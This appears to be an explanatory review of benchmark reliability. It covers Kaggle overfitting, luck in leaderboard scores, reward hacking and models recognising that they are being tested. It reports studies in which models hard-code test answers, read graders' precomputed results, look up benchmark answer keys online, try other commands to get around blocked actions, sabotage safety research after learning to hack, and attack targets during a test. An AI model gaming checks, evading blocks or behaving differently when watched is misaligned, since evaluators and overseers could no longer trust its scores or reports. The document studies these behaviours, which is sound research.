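Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for both without knowing which examples are in which part. During the competition they see only their public scores, but the private scores decide the winner. The difference between a contestant's public and private scores is therefore a good estimate of the adaptivity gap.

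The researchers found very little overfitting. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, the public and private results matched closely overall. The exception had not split its data properly. Two more competitions showed substantial differences among the top tenth of entries. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other had taken all its data from seven people. Elsewhere the effect on accuracy was typically below 1 percentage point. Small differences still occurred more often than chance would predict, especially among the top entries.

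Large test sets explain part of this, as the worked example suggests. The most popular competition received 35,247 entries but had 249,344 public test examples. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because a speech recognition competition had 24,263 entries and only 3,171 public examples, yet its top entries did slightly better on the private part. Many contestants probably used the same standard software, so their models made similar mistakes and had fewer independent chances of scoring well by luck.

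In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. When they ran existing models on the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

Overfitting to the old test could explain such drops, but so could harder new images or chance in which images were sampled. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about one percentage point of the drop.

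Comparing newer and older models helped to separate the other two explanations. If adaptation had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had spent longer tuning them on the old images, but they generally lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. The models' ranking barely changed on either new test, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues also almost exactly restored the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest new images. They concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

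These results weaken the idea that a test score quickly becomes useless once people compete over it. Kaggle contestants had a strong incentive to raise their public scores, yet those scores remained a good guide to the private ones. But both studies compared scores on one set of questions with scores on another set of much the same kind, and did not test whether the questions reflected what anyone ultimately wanted. The stroke model could have had an adaptivity gap of zero and still been useless for finding people at risk of a stroke.

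### What changed when models began training on the web

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle study, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks worked because their rankings carried over to new data, even though the scores did not. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

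Hardt thinks language models have weakened this stability in two ways. The models train on huge collections of web text, so evaluators cannot know how much each one has trained for a given task, and a weaker model may score higher only because it trained more for that task. Benchmarks also now combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the leaders, even though the leaders themselves have not changed.

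He recommends giving every model the same practice before the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a way to do this without a separate set of practice questions. They trained each model on one example with a known answer. Then they had it answer each benchmark question many times and rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer, without showing it the correct answers.

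They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math, a small model for mathematics, and to versions that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. In the original reports, those versions beat the base model by 27 percentage points on average. The gap almost disappeared once all the models had received the same practice. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept their lead.

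Training on the test questions could cause overfitting, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on both halves were nearly the same. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That seems right for these small models, but the extra training still had practical value, since the base model performs worse as released.

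Familiarity can arise without a leak of the test questions. Like a leak, it can happen by accident, because web text contains plenty of school mathematics.

Luck still matters, and it matters more when many models have similar scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflated the top score on each of 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated the inflation at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

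For SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points across 173 models. This is much less than the 5 points in the worked example, mostly because real models differ in ability and tend to succeed on the same tasks. But it is still larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025.

To test their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The inflation in the winner's score comes from the limited number of tasks, so keeping the questions secret would not remove it. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

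## Reward hacking and models that recognise tests

Adding questions to a test reduces the role of luck but does not prevent reward hacking.

### How training selects a trick

Researchers mostly associate reward hacking with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that repeats three steps. The model produces several attempts at a task. A scoring rule rates each attempt, for example by running automated tests on a program the model wrote. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the highly rated ones more likely, regardless of why they scored well.

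Suppose a model is learning to write programs. In 99% of its attempts it tries to solve the problem, and 20% of those attempts pass. In the other 1% it uses a trick that satisfies the tests without solving anything, such as writing in the expected answers, and these attempts always pass. In a simple model of training, the ratio of trick attempts to honest ones grows exponentially:

trick / honest = (1/99) × e^(0.8t)

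Here t is the amount of training, and 0.8 is the difference between the two pass rates.

| t | Attempts using the trick | Pass rate | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 36% | 48% | 13% |
| 10 | 97% | 97% | 0.6% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think the training had gone very well.

The example assumes that honest skill stays fixed. In practice, training also improves honest attempts, which shrinks the trick's advantage. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time from the start, the trick would still make up less than 3% of attempts at t = 10. Hacking should therefore spread fastest on tasks where honest attempts usually fail. Training can reinforce the trick only after it has turned up at least once.

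Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, produced something close to this in a real model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that a correct program would fail, and gave it hints about the available tricks. In some runs the model never learned to hack, but in the rest its hacking rate reached about 100% by the end of training, which took only 24 steps.

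Unlike gaming by a law school, a hack can spread through training by selection alone, without anyone having to notice that it scores well. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built an automated scorer to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with this scorer mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used those models' answers to train new ones.

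Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, which shows up as a lower score on a fresh test. The model at t = 10 would pass about 97% of new problems too, if the same kind of flawed tests checked them. Its adaptivity gap would be roughly zero, so a held-out test set would not reveal the hacking. To detect it, somebody has to change the scoring rule or read the programs.

### How often models do it

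How often a model reward hacks depends heavily on the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on a set of tasks called HCAST. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it hacked more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it eventually hacked in every run. When asked to write a fast program, for instance, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated.

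METR suspects that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, though the tasks may also have been harder. People who attempted METR's tasks for comparison earned more money for higher scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. However, these people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

METR had to judge what counted as a hack, and some cases were ambiguous. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided most of that difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so that a test might accept only 3 where the right answer was 2. They told the models to prioritise the written task over the tests, so any pass meant a model had taken a shortcut.

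OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks adapted from SWE-bench when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% when one expected value was wrong.

Results from tests published in 2026 vary just as much. *BAITBENCH* planted optional shortcuts in artificial machine learning tasks, and its judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* used 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's hacking in one setting did not predict its hacking in another, so a single rate describes a model poorly.

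It is also unclear whether more capable models hack more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, but that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, except that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

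### Learned habits and improvised tricks

A model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, so METR treats the hacking as a habit the model learned in training and carried over to similar tasks. Rogero describes a supporting experiment by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They set up conflicts between what people had asked for and what an automated grader would reward, and o3 increasingly favoured the grader as its training progressed.

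Telling models not to hack did little to stop them. On one task, o3 planned a hack in 80% of METR's runs, and just as often after METR added "Please do not cheat." The figure rose to 95% when METR asked it to use only the methods the task's designer had intended, but with 20 runs per prompt, that is a difference of three runs and could be chance. In BAITBENCH, prompts that stressed valid methods reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points.

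Zhong and colleagues had much more success with a longer instruction telling the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a looser prompt to 1%. On the harder SWE-bench tasks the wording mattered less, but giving GPT-5 a way to flag a task for a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less to this option. These instructions may have worked better than METR's prompts, which only prohibited the hack, because they gave the model something else to do with an impossible task.

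Some tricks are too specific to a test for training to have taught them directly. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions require searching the web. The model then looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it, succeeding twice and failing 16 times.

Cursor, which makes coding software, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. The review classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Automated reviews can be wrong, but even half that rate would make the benchmark score hard to interpret.

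An agent that identifies a benchmark and searches for its answers is much more like a dean studying the ranking formula than the goblin case is, because it uses information about the measure to decide what to do. But it lacks a dean's reason to care about the result, because it has no applicants or donors to lose. The most likely explanation is that training gives the agent a general tendency to look for shortcuts, and the agent works out the details during the task.

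METR suggests fixing the scoring rule whenever someone discovers a hack, so that later training no longer rewards it. An improvising agent may then find another hack. When Alibaba's Qwen developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests preserved performance on those tasks but stopped only some ways of cheating.

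### Telling a model that the hack is allowed

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how learning to reward hack affects a model's other behaviour. As Jose and Stastny describe it, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to exploit the tests, then also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. Rogero adds that further training on human feedback removed this misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

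The researchers then changed the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny found the same thing with their Llama model. Models trained with statements such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" in their prompts scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to hack. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

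This looks something like interpretation, because the model learned something different when the prompt changed the meaning of the hack, even though the tasks and the scoring rule stayed the same. Similarly, an employee asked to break into their company's computers as a security check may learn how to break in without becoming a thief.

Jose and Stastny's main experiment makes that reading harder to accept. Before the coding tasks, they trained a model on roughly 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. If the model's opinion of hacking determined what else it learned, the documents should have worked about as well as the prompt.

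Hackers trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, while hackers with neither the documents nor the permissive prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Some of the misbehaviour was present before the coding tasks, but it increased considerably during them.

A simpler explanation is that a model with permission in its prompt is following an instruction when it hacks, so training is less likely to change its behaviour elsewhere. Rogero writes that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and that others have found gaps in it. The hack became more common during training with or without permission, so permission changed only the side effects.

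### Models that recognise a test

Reward hacking in training changes the model itself. A test can also change behaviour temporarily, for only as long as the test lasts, as in Campbell's older meaning of reactivity. Evaluation awareness, in which a model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested, could have this effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) both compare evaluation awareness with the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to act differently when they know someone is studying them.

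Signs that models recognise tests are now very common. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This does not show that the model concluded it was being evaluated, and a cautious model might raise the question in ordinary use too.

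Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 use a measure closer to behaviour. A judge scores each transcript using readings of the model's internal activity, and gives high scores where awareness of a test appears to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts the share of high-scoring transcripts at 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

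It is not obvious in advance whether recognising a test will make a model behave better or worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model's written reasoning is not enough to tell whether it has recognised a test, because a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use internally but rarely mention the difference (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026).

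Training appears to strengthen this recognition. Feng and colleagues compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 that its developers had published from successive stages of training. The model wrote about being tested at similar rates after the first two stages, but substantially more often after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

### Whether recognition changes what a model does

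*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers in a task called Donation Bet. When the researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias fell greatly in almost all the models. This is good evidence that telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. But an explicit note may also work as a request to be careful, and the experiment cannot show how a model behaves when it only suspects a test.

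Other researchers have altered models' internal activity directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Anthropic found that inhibiting Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

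Feng and colleagues identified a weakness in experiments of this kind. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested might also suppress whatever makes it refuse harmful requests, and the model would then behave worse even if that awareness had never affected its behaviour. They found 5,000 neurons, the small units inside a model, that were unusually active or inactive when the model QwQ-32B wrote about being tested. Holding those neurons at their ordinary average nearly eliminated such remarks but also reduced refusals, including in answers where the model had not mentioned a test.

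The written remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. The same neurons also contributed directly to refusing. When the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned, while remarks about tests remained rare. The earlier experiments may therefore have overstated the effect of awareness. Feng and colleagues studied refusals in one open model, so the proportions could be quite different in Claude.

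A model can answer differently when its prompt mentions an evaluation. This can reasonably be called a reaction in Campbell's sense, whether or not the model cares about the result.

There is also some evidence that how a model interprets a test affects its behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. People in psychology experiments likewise guess what the researcher wants. However, the model may already have been leaning towards an answer and described the test to match.

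The main argument against calling a change in behaviour between tests and real use a reaction to being tested is that test prompts differ from ordinary requests in many ways. A test prompt may be oddly worded or describe an unlikely situation, and a model could respond to those features without representing the prompt as a test. The problem would then be with the prompts, and more realistic ones could fix it. If the model does respond to being tested, realistic prompts help only as long as it cannot distinguish them from real requests.

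A model's statement that it is in a test can also be a poor guide to why it acted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. A belief that nothing was real cannot explain those attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it thinks the situation is simulated.
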